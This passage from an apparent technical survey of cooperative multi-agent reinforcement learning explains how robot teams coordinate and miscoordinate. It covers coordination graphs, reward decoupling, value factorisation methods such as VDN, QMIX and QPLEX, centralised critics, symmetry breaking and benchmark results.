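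If every pair of robots needs an edge, there are (7² − 7)/2 = 21 edges and 756 pairwise values. That is still a small number, but pairwise values may no longer be adequate. Suppose a package earns 10 points if three robots lift it together and nothing otherwise. No sum of individual and pairwise values can reproduce that reward, because it depends on all three actions at once. Edges that connect three robots can represent it, but covering every group of three among seven robots takes 35 edges with 216 values each, or 7,560 values in total. For a coupling factor of seven, one edge would have to connect the whole team, and its table would again have 279,936 entries.

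The robots also need a way to find the best joint action. They can't simply choose their own highest values, because the pairwise functions depend on what their neighbours do. Instead they send messages along the edges. Robot i sends robot j the following value for each action aⱼ that robot j might take:

mᵢⱼ(aⱼ) = max over aᵢ of [ fᵢ(aᵢ) + fᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) + messages to i from its other neighbours ]

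In other words, each message gives the best total that one side of the graph can achieve for each choice the receiver might make.

Suppose robots 1 and 2 can lift a table or wait, with the usual scores. Robot 3 can hold a door open or leave to earn 2 points elsewhere. If robot 2 lifts and robot 3 has left, the door damages the table and the team loses 12 points. Robot 1's message to robot 2 is "10 if you lift, 0 if you wait". Robot 3's message to robot 2 is "0 if you lift, 2 if you wait", since robot 3 does best to hold the door if robot 2 lifts and to leave if robot 2 waits. Robot 2 adds the messages, gets 10 for lifting and 2 for waiting, and lifts. Its message to robot 3 is "10 if you hold the door, 0 if you leave", since robots 1 and 2 do best to lift if the door is held and to wait if it isn't. Leaving would add only 2 points, so robot 3 holds the door. Robots 1 and 3 never have to contact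 each other.

Suppose robot 2's message to robot 3 gets lost, and robot 3 treats the missing values as zero and considers only its own 2 points. It leaves while the others lift, and the team scores 10 + 2 − 12 = 0. If the carriers had waited, the team would have scored 2. A scheme that relies on messages therefore needs a sensible default for when they don't arrive, such as having the carriers wait for confirmation that robot 3 is holding the door.

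In a line or any other graph without loops, this procedure finds the best joint action for the learned values. In a graph with loops, messages can circulate and reinforce themselves. Subtracting the average from each message often makes the messages settle, according to *Deep Coordination Graphs*, but there is no general guarantee. *Non-Linear Coordination Graphs* (2022) also notes that the common message-passing methods work only if the team's value is a sum of parts.

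Coordination can also be slow because the robots may need several rounds of messages before every action. *Context-Aware Sparse Deep Coordination Graphs* (2021) describes this as impractical for most applications with limited computing power and bandwidth, and proposes learning graphs with fewer edges. Leaving out an edge between two robots saves messages at every step, but the robots can then no longer represent how their two actions combine.

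### Whose reward to count

Freed, Kapoor and colleagues (2021) introduced partial reward decoupling (PRD) in *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling*. PRD removes from each robot's learning signal the rewards that the robot could not have influenced. For every robot i and time step t, it estimates a relevant set, the robots whose expected future rewards depend on what robot i does at time t. It then counts only those robots' rewards in robot i's advantage.

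Suppose robots 1 and 2 earn 6 points by carrying a table, while robot 3 sweeps another room and earns 0 or 10 with equal chance. Under the team reward, robot 1 can receive 6 for a lift on one attempt and 16 for the same lift on the next. If robot 3 is outside the relevant set, robot 1 receives 6 every time. It loses no useful information, because nothing it does affects robot 3's earnings. If robot 3 later has to use the same doorway as the carriers, it joins the relevant set for as long as they can delay it.

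Freed and colleagues found that PRD made policy-gradient estimates less noisy. In their tests on a range of tasks, PRD needed less data, trained more stably and reached better final results than several other actor-critic methods, including COMA. Unlike PRD, COMA does not use separate reward records for each robot.

PRD needs those records, which many tasks don't provide. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) lists this among the limits of the first version. Another is that each robot's update takes as many critic evaluations as there are robots, so a team of five needs 25 evaluations and a team of 20 needs 400. In a task where every robot affects every other, the relevant set is the whole team, so PRD does extra computation and still gives each robot the full team reward. Wrongly excluding a teammate from the set is probably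 worse than including too many, because the robot then has no reason to avoid obstructing that teammate.

Robots can also give their teammates' interests a partial weight. When two of Berenji and Vengerov's agents want the same opportunity, the closer one has first claim. It gives way if

Sδ₁ − (1 − S)δ₂ < 0

where δ₁ is what the closer agent would lose by taking its next-best option, δ₂ is the other agent's loss, and S is a selfishness setting between 0 and 1. If the losses are 4 and 10, an agent with S at 0.5 gives way, since 2 − 5 is negative, but one with S at 0.8 keeps its claim. Berenji and Vengerov found that the setting with the highest combined reward lay between the extremes and varied with the parameters of the simulation. Weighing both agents' losses equally was not the best choice.

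### Learning what to say

In all the schemes so far, a person decides what a message means. Robots can also learn their own messages. Each robot's network produces a signal along with its action, its teammates receive the signal as an extra input, and training adjusts both signals and actions according to the reward. In their 2022 review, Wang and colleagues argue that hand-written protocols limit the benefits of communication because they depend on the designer's intuition. But they found no conclusive evidence about what information robots need to exchange to learn an optimal policy.

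Robots that learn to communicate must also learn whom to listen to, within the range and bandwidth of real radios. Learned communication can save effort only if they learn to ignore most of the messages they could receive. Choosing whom to listen to gets harder as the team grows. If every robot sends a separate message to every other, five robots exchange 20 messages per step and 20 robots exchange 380. Wang and colleagues describe a "chatter problem" in which robots receive so many messages, some contradictory, that the messages act as noise and worsen performance. Tan's short-sighted hunters had a similar problem with just one partner.

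### Traces in a tunnel

Ants coordinate partly by leaving traces in their surroundings that affect what other ants do later, a process called stigmergy. Aina and Ha (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested a virtual version with simulated robots that travel through a narrow tunnel, collect pellets and bring them home. Each robot moves one cell at a time or stops. It receives rewards for getting closer to its goal, picking up a pellet and delivering it, and a penalty for some collisions. One robot can do the job alone, so the coupling factor is 1, but every robot has to use the same tunnel.

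Aina and Ha began with independent deep Q-learners, each with its own network, in teams of one to five. The robots did well alone and in pairs, but performance fell as the team grew towards five. Rewarding the whole team instead of individual robots did not solve the problem. In a typical failure, four robots trained with a team reward jammed the tunnel.

The next version gave the robots a shared virtual map. As a robot moves, it marks its cell with information about its activity, including whether it is carrying a pellet and which action it took. The strength ρ of the occupancy mark changes according to

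ρ(t + 1) = (1 − α)ρ(t) + β

where α is the rate of decay and β is the amount added by new activity. If α is 0.1 and no robot returns, a mark falls to about 35 per cent of its original strength after ten steps. Robots read only the marks in nearby cells, so they learn about recent traffic without exchanging direct messages. With the map, teams of three and four learned to space themselves out before the tunnel and give way inside it. Five robots could still get stuck.

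Aina and Ha solved the five-robot case with a curriculum. They first trained two robots together, then froze their policies and added a third robot that learned from scratch. They repeated this process for each new robot. Each newcomer therefore had teammates with fixed policies, which removes much of the non-stationarity. However, after the first two, the robots have to be trained one at a time, and the earlier robots can't adapt to the later ones while their policies are frozen.

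In another comparison, Aina and Ha counted successful trips per episode for teams of up to eight robots. Their complete method, S-MADRL, also gave robots a measure of how crowded the tunnel was.

| Robots | Independent deep Q-learning | MADDPG | MAPPO | S-MADRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 33 | 43 | 46 |
| 2 | 63 | 33 | 99 | 87 |
| 3 | 99 | 17 | 92 | 102 |
| 4 | 73 | 28 | 57 | 115 |
| 5 | 79 | 3 | 21 | 114 |
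| 6 | 43 | 3 | 22 | 105 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 3 | 109 |
| 8 | 35 | 1 | 2 | 110 |

These counts fit poorly with the claim that independent learners could not handle three robots, since they made the most trips at that size. Five independent learners also made more trips in total than two did, although the average per robot fell from about 32 to 16. The decline is clearer in larger teams. MAPPO, which uses team-wide information in training, was the best method for two robots but almost stopped working with seven or eight.

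S-MADRL avoided that collapse, but adding robots beyond the fourth hardly changed the total number of trips. Four robots made 115 trips and eight made 110, so the average per robot fell from about 29 to 14. Three robots shared the work equally, but the best teams of four and five divided it unequally. In one five-robot run, two robots stayed idle while the others carried pellets, which kept the tunnel clear.

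Aina and Ha ran all their tests in simulation. They report no version of MAPPO with the same map or curriculum, so it is unclear how much of S-MADRL's lead comes from independent learning and how much from the map and the curriculum. Physical robots would need something to store the traces, such as networked servers or radio-frequency tags. If they used servers, lost messages could leave the map out of date, and a robot might enter an occupied tunnel that the map shows as empty.

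Idle robots were useful here because one robot can carry a pellet alone, so the team could reduce interactions by using fewer robots. This does not work for a package that takes three robots to lift, because two cannot move it if the third stays out of the way to prevent a jam.

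## Why can methods that train the whole team still miscoordinate?

The rovers in the coupling experiments often failed because they almost never saw a success. Team training can also fail in games so small that the learners see every payoff thousands of times. In some of these games the team's value function cannot represent the payoffs, and in others the robots' separate policies cannot produce the right combination of actions. A team that coordinated well in training can also miscoordinate later if conditions change and the robots have no way to agree on a new plan.

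### A sum that hides the best joint action

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, tested value factorisation on a game with two agents and three actions each.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

As in the climbing game, the best joint action shares its row and column with heavy penalties. The agents chose actions at random for 20,000 steps, so they had ample data on all nine combinations.

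VDN has to approximate this table with a sum Q₁ + Q₂, and training looks for the sum with the smallest squared error. When all nine cells are equally common, the best estimate for a cell is its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. Row A and column A average −5.3, the other rows and columns average −4, and the whole table averages −4.4. The estimates are therefore:

- both agents play A: −5.3 − 5.3 + 4.4 = −6.2
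- only one plays A: −5.3 − 4 + 4.4 = −4.9
- neither plays A: −4 − 4 + 4.4 = −3.6

The cell with the highest reward gets the lowest estimate, so both agents avoid A and the team receives 0 instead of 8. Son and colleagues' trained VDN showed the same pattern, estimating −5.4 for the best cell and between −3.0 and −3.6 for the four cells with a reward of 0.

In this game VDN ranks actions as independent learners would, because the row averages are the values agent 1 would estimate if it learned alone against a random partner. If agent 2 plays A with probability p, A is worth 20p − 12 to agent 1, and B is worth −12p. A is better only when p is above 37.5 per cent, but a random partner plays A 33 per cent of the time. A coordination graph with an edge between the two agents could store the payoff table exactly.

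A sum can also cause a mistake in an earlier decision. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a two-step game in which agent 1 first chooses between a safe state, which always pays 7, and a risky one. In the risky state, the team earns 8 if both agents pick their second action, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The best-fitting sum under random play ranks the actions in the risky state correctly but values the best combination at only 6.5. Agent 1 therefore chooses the safe state, and the agents never reach the risky one, where they would have coordinated.

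### Why a monotonic mix can fail too

QMIX can represent that risky state exactly, because picking the second action always helps, whatever the partner does. But monotonic mixing requires each agent to have a single ranking of its actions that holds for every partner action. No such ranking exists in Son and colleagues' game, because A is agent 1's best action when its partner plays A and its worst when its partner plays B.

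Suppose QMIX ranks A last for both agents. Its estimate for the best cell then can't exceed its estimate for any of the four penalty cells. The closest fit gives all five cells their average, −8, and leaves the others at 0. Son and colleagues' trained QMIX learned −8.08 and roughly 0. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) instead gives −12 as QMIX's value for the best cell. That can't be the best fit, because −12 in all five cells produces a total squared error of 400, compared with 320 for −8.

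Ranking A first would fit this game even better. QMIX could value the best cell at 8 and every other cell at −6, with an error of 288, and both agents would choose correctly. The monotonic restriction therefore doesn't force the wrong choice here. Training probably ranked A last early on, because A has the worst average, and then got stuck.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) made the game harder in *QPLEX* by raising the payoffs for (B, B) and (C, C) from 0 to 6. The best table that ranks A first now has a larger error (486) than one that ranks A last (344), so even a QMIX learner that minimised its error perfectly would miss the payoff of 8. In their experiment, both VDN and QMIX settled on an inferior joint action.

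Wang, Ren and colleagues also found that VDN and QMIX can be unstable. In a task with two states, two agents and one rewarding combination of actions, the value estimates of both methods diverged under purely random exploration, while those of less restricted methods converged.

### Three ways around the restriction

QTRAN uses one network to learn the joint values without restriction, and separate values for each agent to choose actions. It does not ask the sum of the separate values to match the joint value everywhere. With a correction V for what the agents cannot see, it aims for

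Σ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) − Q(h, a) + V(h) = 0 when every agent takes its own favourite action, and ≥ 0 otherwise

The sum of the agents' values must be correct for the best joint action, but it can be too high for other joint actions as long as it stays below the best one's value. In the trained solution, the two agents valued A at 3.84 and 4.16, which add up to the correct payoff of 8 when both play A. When only agent 1 played A, the sum was about 6.1, although the true payoff was −12. This error is harmless because 6.1 is still less than 8.

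QTRAN enforces these conditions by adding penalties to the training error, so a trained network can still violate them. Son and colleagues found the second condition too loose to guide learning well. Their variant QTRAN-alt requires the sum to match the joint value for at least one of each agent's actions, with the partners' actions held fixed. This makes good and bad joint actions easier to tell apart.

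Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic mix but changes how much each error counts. In ordinary training, the error for each joint action counts in proportion to how often the team tries that action, so exploration can make the fit worse. Son and colleagues saw this in a task where ten agents shared a resource. VDN and QMIX found the best allocation when exploration decreased over time, but did much worse when the agents kept exploring fully.

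Rashid and colleagues give full weight to joint actions that might be the best and a smaller weight, α, to the rest. In the harder version of the game, with full weight on A, A and α at 0.1, the table that correctly ranks A first now has a lower weighted error (48.6) than the one that ranks it last (about 117). A practical version gives full weight to any joint action whose current estimate is too low. They proved that, with a small enough α, both weightings recover the best joint action in an idealised setting with exact tables. The method also needs a second, unrestricted network to supply accurate training targets.

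QPLEX changes the form of the estimate:

Q_tot(h, a) = Σ Vᵢ(h) + Σ λᵢ(h, a) Aᵢ(h, aᵢ), with every λᵢ above 0

Vᵢ is the value of agent i's favourite action, and the advantage Aᵢ is the value of the action it takes minus Vᵢ, so Aᵢ is never positive. The weights λᵢ can depend on the whole joint action, which a sum or a monotonic mix does not allow. Suppose the Vᵢ add up to 8, and each agent's advantage is 0 for A and −1 for B. If only agent 2 plays B, a weight of 20 on its advantage gives 8 − 20 = −12. If both play B, a weight of 4 on each advantage gives 8 − 4 − 4 = 0. Both estimates match the original table, and each agent still prefers A. Wang, Ren and colleagues proved that QPLEX can represent any value function that satisfies IGM, the condition that the agents' separate favourite actions make up the team's best joint action.

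### Raising the penalty for a lone capture

Son and colleagues then tested VDN, QMIX and QTRAN in a longer task, where two or four predators chased prey on a grid for 100 steps. The team earned 1 point when at least two predators caught a prey together and lost P points when one caught it alone. In immediate reward, a predator with one partner gains on average from attempting a catch if the probability that its partner joins in is above P/(1 + P). That threshold is 33 per cent for a penalty of 0.5, 50 per cent for 1 and 60 per cent for 1.5.

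| Predators | Penalty | VDN and QMIX | QTRAN-base | QTRAN-alt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | learned to catch prey, but slowly | learned faster | learned faster |
| 2 | 1 and 1.5 | limited cooperation, mostly avoided penalties | cooperated well | cooperated well, and learned faster than QTRAN-base |
| 4 | 0.5 | learned to catch prey, but slowly | learned faster | highest score |
| 4 | 1 | ran away from prey | positive score, reached late | highest score |
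| 4 | 1.5 | ran away from prey | never a positive score | score kept rising up to 10 million steps |

Running away corresponds to avoiding action A in the matrix game. The four-predator teams also chased two prey instead of one, so the difference in results between team sizes doesn't come from the number of predators alone.

Rashid and colleagues used a harder version with eight agents, partial views and a penalty of 2. QMIX never learned a policy with a positive return, and neither did MADDPG or MASAC, another method with a centralised critic. Both versions of weighted QMIX solved the task faster than QTRAN.

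QPLEX also failed, although it had solved the harder matrix game and has no comparable limit on what it can represent. Being able to represent the right values evidently does not guarantee learning them. QTRAN's success in a matrix game was also a poor guide to its performance on larger tasks. It did worst of the methods that Wang, Ren and colleagues compared in simulated StarCraft battles.

### What a centralised critic adds

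MADDPG does not factorise the team's value, so it must have failed for another reason. Its critic could represent any payoff table, but each robot's policy still has to do well on average over its partner's actions.

In the original matrix game, a perfect centralised critic rates the joint action (A, A) at 8. While agent 2 still acts at random, the critic rates agent 1's choice of A at 8 a third of the time and −12 otherwise, which averages −5.3. When agent 1 chooses B, the average is −4. A perfect local critic gives these same averages directly, so agent 1 learns to prefer B to A with either critic.

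Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that centralised and decentralised critics give the same expected policy updates in general, provided that both critics have converged and the agents remember a fixed number of past steps. They point out that this is partly reassuring, because the centralised critic doesn't push separate policies towards a plan that only a central controller could carry out. It also means that the centralised critic doesn't remove bad equilibria. Their experiments on the climbing game, with 50 runs per method, supported the theory.

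Individual updates do differ. The local critic rates A at −5.3 every time, while the centralised critic's ratings have a standard deviation of 9.4 around that average. For any pair of perfect critics, the extra variance in the ratings is

E[ Var( Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ) ]

which is how much the value still varies, on average, once robot i's own history and action are known. If two robots sweep separate rooms for separate rewards, this is zero. It is large when the result depends heavily on what the partner does, so a centralised critic adds the most noise in the tasks that demand the most coordination.

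*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the choice between a centralised and a local critic as a trade-off between bias (systematic error) and variance. A local critic goes out of date as its partners learn. According to the paper, with a moderate number of agents a centralised critic should learn more stably and with less bias, which may make up for its noisier policy updates. Larger teams make both options harder, because the centralised critic's policy updates become noisier and a local critic has to predict returns that depend on more unseen partners.

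The same study finds that critics given only the state of the world are inherently biased. Suppose robot 2 may or may not have noticed that a door is locked. The door and the robots are in the same positions in both cases, so such a critic assigns both the same value, even though robot 2 will act differently in each.

Lyu and colleagues tested standard implementations on a wide range of tasks and found that local critics often did better than centralized ones. To keep the comparison fair, they trained both kinds of critics on histories rather than states. Many published methods use the state instead, so the result does not apply directly to them.

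### Two identical robots at a doorway

When two robots meet at a doorway, one should go and the other should wait. In *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) reduce this kind of problem to the XOR game, which gives two agents a reward of 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one.

Suppose both robots run the same policy, see the same thing and have no label that distinguishes them. If the policy chooses "go" with probability q, their actions differ with probability

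q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

Robots that share a policy can miscoordinate when they need to take different actions. Suppose two robots receive the same observation and must choose different actions from two options. If each independently chooses the first action with probability q, they succeed with probability 2q(1 − q). This is at most 0.5, when q is 0.5, and it is 0 if the policy is deterministic. If n robots need n different actions, the best shared policy succeeds with probability n!/nⁿ, which is 22 per cent for three robots and 9 per cent for four. Better training can't raise these limits, even with a critic that estimates every payoff exactly.

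Fu and colleagues also proved that no factorisation that satisfies IGM can reproduce the XOR payoffs exactly. But a team can act well without exact values. Rashid and colleagues show that in the mirror-image game, which rewards matching actions, QMIX's best fit gives one winning combination its full value of 1 and the other three combinations 1/3, so the agents can pick the winning one. In the XOR game this works only if the agents have different value functions, since two agents with the same one would pick the same action.

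Giving agents identities or separate policies removes the 50 per cent limit. Fu and colleagues proved that policy gradients with separate policies can learn an optimal solution to the XOR game. They also tested a longer version in which two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow bridge and have to swap places. At every step, each agent receives a penalty proportional to its distance from its goal.

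| Method | Average reward | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| QPLEX | −1.48 | 1.30 |
| QMIX | −1.18 | 0.70 |
| Policy gradient, shared policy | −0.64 | 0.02 |
| Policy gradient, shared policy with identities | −0.48 | 0.00 |
| Policy gradient, separate policies | −0.48 | 0.00 |
| Best possible | −0.48 | – |

Separate policies settle on one convention, such as robot 1 always crossing first. They can't alternate at random between the two good conventions, because independent choices would sometimes send both robots onto the bridge. Sequential choice, as in the Multi-Agent Transformer, makes this possible because robot 2's action can depend on robot 1's:

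π(a₁, a₂) = π₁(a₁) π₂(a₂ | a₁)

With sequential policies, each robot chooses its action based on what the robots before it chose, so if robot 1 waits, robot 2 can cross. In a four-agent version of the XOR game, 24 of the 256 joint actions succeed. Separate policies always converged to one of these, while sequential policies covered all 24. However, Fu and colleagues found that sequential policies were slower to train, particularly with many agents.

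Sequential choice also requires deciding which robot goes first. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) points out that for identical robots without labels, agreeing on an order is itself a symmetry-breaking problem. A classic result in distributed computing shows that anonymous, identical machines can't solve this problem deterministically.

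In a method called Diamond Attention, each robot draws a random number at every step and broadcasts it, and the numbers determine the robots' ranking. Each robot's network then ignores the robots ranked below it and takes account of those above it, so the top robot decides from the task alone and the others can adapt. All the robots act after one broadcast, whereas choosing in sequence takes one round per robot. Two robots that drew random numbers without sharing them would remain at the 50 per cent limit, but because they share them, both know which one drew the higher number.

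Diamond Attention succeeded every time in the two-agent and three-agent XOR games, while deterministic methods stayed near 0.5 in the two-agent game. But it failed when Patil and colleagues trained it with two agents and three actions and then added a third agent. The ranking determines which robot has priority, but the robots still have to learn what to do at each rank.

### Agreeing again after training

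Identities determine which robot does what, but the right assignment may change later. In *Position*, an October 2026 position paper, Lee, Sathish and colleagues argue that coordination at run time should be part of the problem from the start. Under centralised training with decentralised execution, the robots lose team-wide information when they begin work. If a bottleneck then forms that no robot can see from its own position, the team cannot realign, however long it trained. Lee and colleagues call this the recoverability gap.

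One proposal is centralised training with mixed execution. A coordinator observes the state of the whole team, perhaps with some delay, and every k steps sends each robot a signal such as a role or a subgoal. Between signals, each robot acts on its own observations and the last signal it received. Unlike robots under a central controller, these robots still choose their own movements. If the coordinator never sends anything useful, the method is equivalent to ordinary decentralised execution.

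The argument starts with N identical robots that each choose one of N lanes. A robot alone in its lane earns the team 1 point, and each robot in a shared lane costs it c points. Robots without labels can do no better in equilibrium than choose at random, and each then collides with probability

1 − (1 − 1/N)^(N − 1)

This is 50 per cent for two robots and 58 per cent for four, and it approaches 63 per cent in large teams. With four robots and c at 1, the team loses about 0.6 points per round on average. With a coordinator that assigns lanes, it earns 4. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that fixed identities would solve this version.

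They therefore add changing conditions. Four robots work for 200 steps. The correct assignment of robots to lanes changes every 25 steps, and only the coordinator can see the changes. Every version with a coordinator beat the decentralised baselines. Recovery time after a change was proportional to k. When k was above 25, the coordinator missed some changes and left the robots with outdated assignments. In one setting, a team that lost its coordinator scored 432, while a team that kept it scored 670.

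This shows that the missing information is valuable, but not that it has to come from a coordinator. Broadcasting the new assignment to all the robots would also let each one look up its own lane. The robots might also work out from their collisions that something had changed. The timing also favours the coordinator, which acts every 25 steps, in phase with the changes, and so is never out of date. If it acted 12 steps after each change, the robots would have the wrong assignment almost half the time.

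Another objection is that robots can already learn to send each other messages. Lee and colleagues reply that learned messages often stop working when a team member changes, scale poorly, and make it harder to tell whether a failure came from bad actions or bad communication. They also consider learned messages complementary to their own approach. Hierarchical methods, in which a manager sets goals for other agents, are even closer to that approach. Lee and colleagues say that researchers usually tie the manager to a particular algorithm and do not study how often it should act or what happens when it fails. This criticism is more a reason to test hierarchical methods differently than evidence that they lack something.

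The coordinator also has a difficult decision to learn. If each of eight robots can take one of ten roles, the coordinator must choose among 100 million combinations. Sending every robot the same signal would leave only ten options, but Lee and colleagues note that this may be too few to express what the team needs.

Lee and colleagues' case for a coordinator is strongest where a central system already exists. In many warehouse fleets, such a system assigns orders and routes while each robot handles its own local movement, so there is little benefit in withholding the system's information from the robots. Lee and colleagues accept that decentralised execution remains appropriate when robots interact weakly or communication is unreliable. They also note that a coordinator adds delay and can fail or send corrupted signals.

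A robot that misses an update can keep its last signal or fall back on its own policy. That may work if the whole team loses contact, but it is riskier if only some robots do. Suppose an update should move robot 1 from lane 1 to lane 2 and robot 2 from lane 2 to lane 3. If only robot 1 receives it, both robots end up in lane 2.

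## Do team-trained methods coordinate better in standard benchmarks?

The matrix games and the lane-changing task each test for one kind of failure. Most jobs involve several kinds, so researchers also compare methods on benchmarks, which are shared simulated tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Team-trained methods often score higher on these benchmarks, but the margin depends on how much each robot can see, how often the team earns a reward and how carefully the researchers tuned each method.

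### Nine algorithms on 25 tasks

Later studies usually start from a comparison of nine methods by Papoudakis and colleagues. Three were independent: IQL, IPPO and IA2C, a simpler actor-critic method. The other six used team-wide information in training: MADDPG, COMA, VDN, QMIX, MAPPO and MAA2C. MAA2C is IA2C with a centralised critic, and MAPPO is IPPO with one, so comparing the methods within each pair comes close to isolating the effect of centralising the critic.

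The tasks included Claus and Boutilier's matrix games, simulated navigation, StarCraft battles and two environments that Papoudakis and colleagues released. In Level-Based Foraging, agents on a grid collect food. Each agent and food item has a level, and the agents next to an item can load it only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. In the Robotic Warehouse, robots fetch requested shelves and bring them to a workstation. Each robot sees only a 3-by-3 patch of cells, and the team gets no reward until it completes a delivery.

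In the matrix games, team training made almost no difference. Agents played the climbing game for 25 rounds, so the best possible total was 275. All nine methods averaged between 170 and 195, close to the 175 they would get by always choosing the joint action worth 7. In the penalty game with k at −25 or below, all nine scored about 50 points out of a possible 250, because they chose the safe action worth 2. Matignon and colleagues' table-based Q-learners had nearly always solved this game once their exploration was well tuned.

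The differences between the methods were clearer in the grid tasks. The table shows each method's best average score during training. Foraging scores run from 0 to 1, and warehouse scores count deliveries.

| Task | IA2C | MAA2C | IPPO | MAPPO | IQL | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 2 agents, small grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Foraging, 4 agents, large grid | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
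| Tiny warehouse, 2 robots | 8.2 | 8.4 | 20.2 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Tiny warehouse, 4 robots | 26.3 | 32.5 | 31.8 | 49.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Small warehouse, 4 robots | 6.5 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 27.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In these two foraging tasks every agent sees the whole grid, so a centralised critic has no extra information. Methods with and without one score about the same. In the warehouse the critic receives information that the robots can't see, but with two robots in the tiny warehouse MAPPO beat IPPO by only 5 per cent. With four robots it won by 55 per cent. Papoudakis and colleagues explain that four robots have to coordinate to avoid getting stuck in the narrow passages, whereas two rarely get stuck.

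Sparse reward explains another part of the pattern. IQL, VDN, QMIX, COMA and MADDPG delivered almost nothing in the warehouse, although all but IQL use team-wide information. Papoudakis and colleagues suspect that the larger networks of the team-trained methods need more frequent rewards. Shorter training may also have contributed, since methods that reuse stored experience, including IQL and QMIX, got 4 million steps in the warehouse while the others got 40 million, but COMA failed even with 40 million.

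The StarCraft results were mixed. In one battle, the team-trained method MAPPO scored 20.4 and its independent counterpart IPPO scored 13.4. In another, the team-trained MAA2C scored 9.0, while the independent IA2C scored 18.6.

### Later comparisons

A smaller 2021 study, *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, found a similar split. In a fully visible game of Space Invaders, independent deep Q-learners beat QMIX and COMA, although MAPPO beat them all. In a navigation task where each agent knew only its partner's target, independent Q-learners matched the team-trained methods once they had memory. In a chase where three predators had to trap a faster prey, independent predators never learned to work together, while those trained with MAPPO did. The study used default settings. Its versions of QMIX and COMA also had memory, which seemed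 to hurt performance in Space Invaders, so their poor scores there may have little to do with team training.

Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Complex Fully Cooperative Tasks*, compared 11 methods on harder tasks, including some with camera-like images. They found QPLEX, MAPPO, MAA2C and CDS the most consistent. CDS builds on QPLEX and rewards agents for behaving differently from one another. Three other methods designed to improve exploration had done well on StarCraft or simulated football but did worse than the standard methods on most of these tasks. None of the 11 methods was an independent learner, so the comparison can't show whether team training was necessary.

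Some of Papadopoulos and colleagues' results contradict the earlier comparison. MAPPO no longer led in the warehouse, averaging 17 deliveries in a hard four-robot version, while CDS averaged about 27 and a decentralised version of the Multi-Agent Transformer about 28. QPLEX, a value factorisation method, made about 12 deliveries there, although Papoudakis and colleagues had concluded that such methods need frequent rewards. QMIX still made none. Longer training could explain part of QPLEX's success, because every method got 40 million steps in the warehouse, ten times what VDN and QMIX had received before.

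Value-factorisation methods did badly in larger teams. With five agents foraging on a 20-by-20 grid, MAA2C scored 0.78 and MAPPO 0.57, while QMIX and QPLEX scored 0.01 or less. Running times also differed greatly. An average warehouse run took 9 hours with MAA2C, 12 hours with MAPPO, 65 hours with QPLEX and 19 days with EMC, one of the exploration methods.

A centralised critic can also reduce performance. In *CAMAR* (2025), a benchmark in which robots with continuous movements find routes past one another, MAPPO did best and IPPO came next, but MADDPG and MASAC succeeded less often than their independent versions. The paper attributes this to the centralised critic's input growing with the size of the team.

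### Equal scores, unequal coordination

All these comparisons rank methods mainly by score, but two teams can earn the same score even if one keeps sending several robots to the same job. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) introduces the Spatial Task Allocation Testbed (STAT) to measure such differences. In STAT, robots choose tasks scattered over a grid, travel to them and carry them out. Every robot sees everything, and once it commits to a task, it can't switch until it finishes. The robots never collide or plan a path, so they only have to coordinate their choice of tasks.

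If several robots choose the same task at the same moment, the closest one gets it and the others lose a step. Suppose three robots pick task A and two pick task B in the same step. Cardei and colleagues count two conflicts, one for each task chosen by more than one robot, and three forced idles, one for each robot that does not get its task. They also measure throughput, the number of tasks completed per time step.

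Nine methods were trained in set-ups with three to nine robots, and every pair of methods was compared within each set-up. A central controller with one output per joint action was feasible only in the three set-ups with three robots.

In 121 of the 276 comparisons, the two methods' average returns were within 1 per cent of each other. In 38 of those 121, one method had at least twice as much forced idling as the other, and in 31 of the 121, one method had at least twice as many conflicts. The three pairs below come from the full results.

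| Set-up | Method | Return | Robots forced idle per decision point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 robots, 6 tasks, smallest grid | IPPO | 215 | 0.040 |
| | MAA2C | 214 | 0.226 |
| 5 robots, 25 tasks, largest grid | IQL | 854 | 0.328 |
| | MAPPO | 846 | 0.107 |
| 5 robots, 100 tasks, largest grid | IQL | 6,106 | 0.154 |
| | MAA2C | 6,090 | 0.017 |

IQL had the most forced idling in every set-up, but IPPO, which is also independent, often had little. In the smallest set-up, IPPO had the least of all nine methods, and the team-trained MAA2C had more than five times as much.

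The 276 comparisons overlap. In seven of the nine set-ups, MAPPO and IPPO have exactly the same published results, presumably because every robot sees everything, so 51 comparisons either pair a set of results with itself or repeat another comparison. Leaving those out does not change the conclusion. By the published averages per decision point, 28 of the remaining 98 similar pairs still differ at least twofold in forced idling. However, these ratios are based on averages over only five training runs, and some of the averages are very uncertain. For example, the central controller's forced idling in the smallest set-up was 0.093 ± 0.073.

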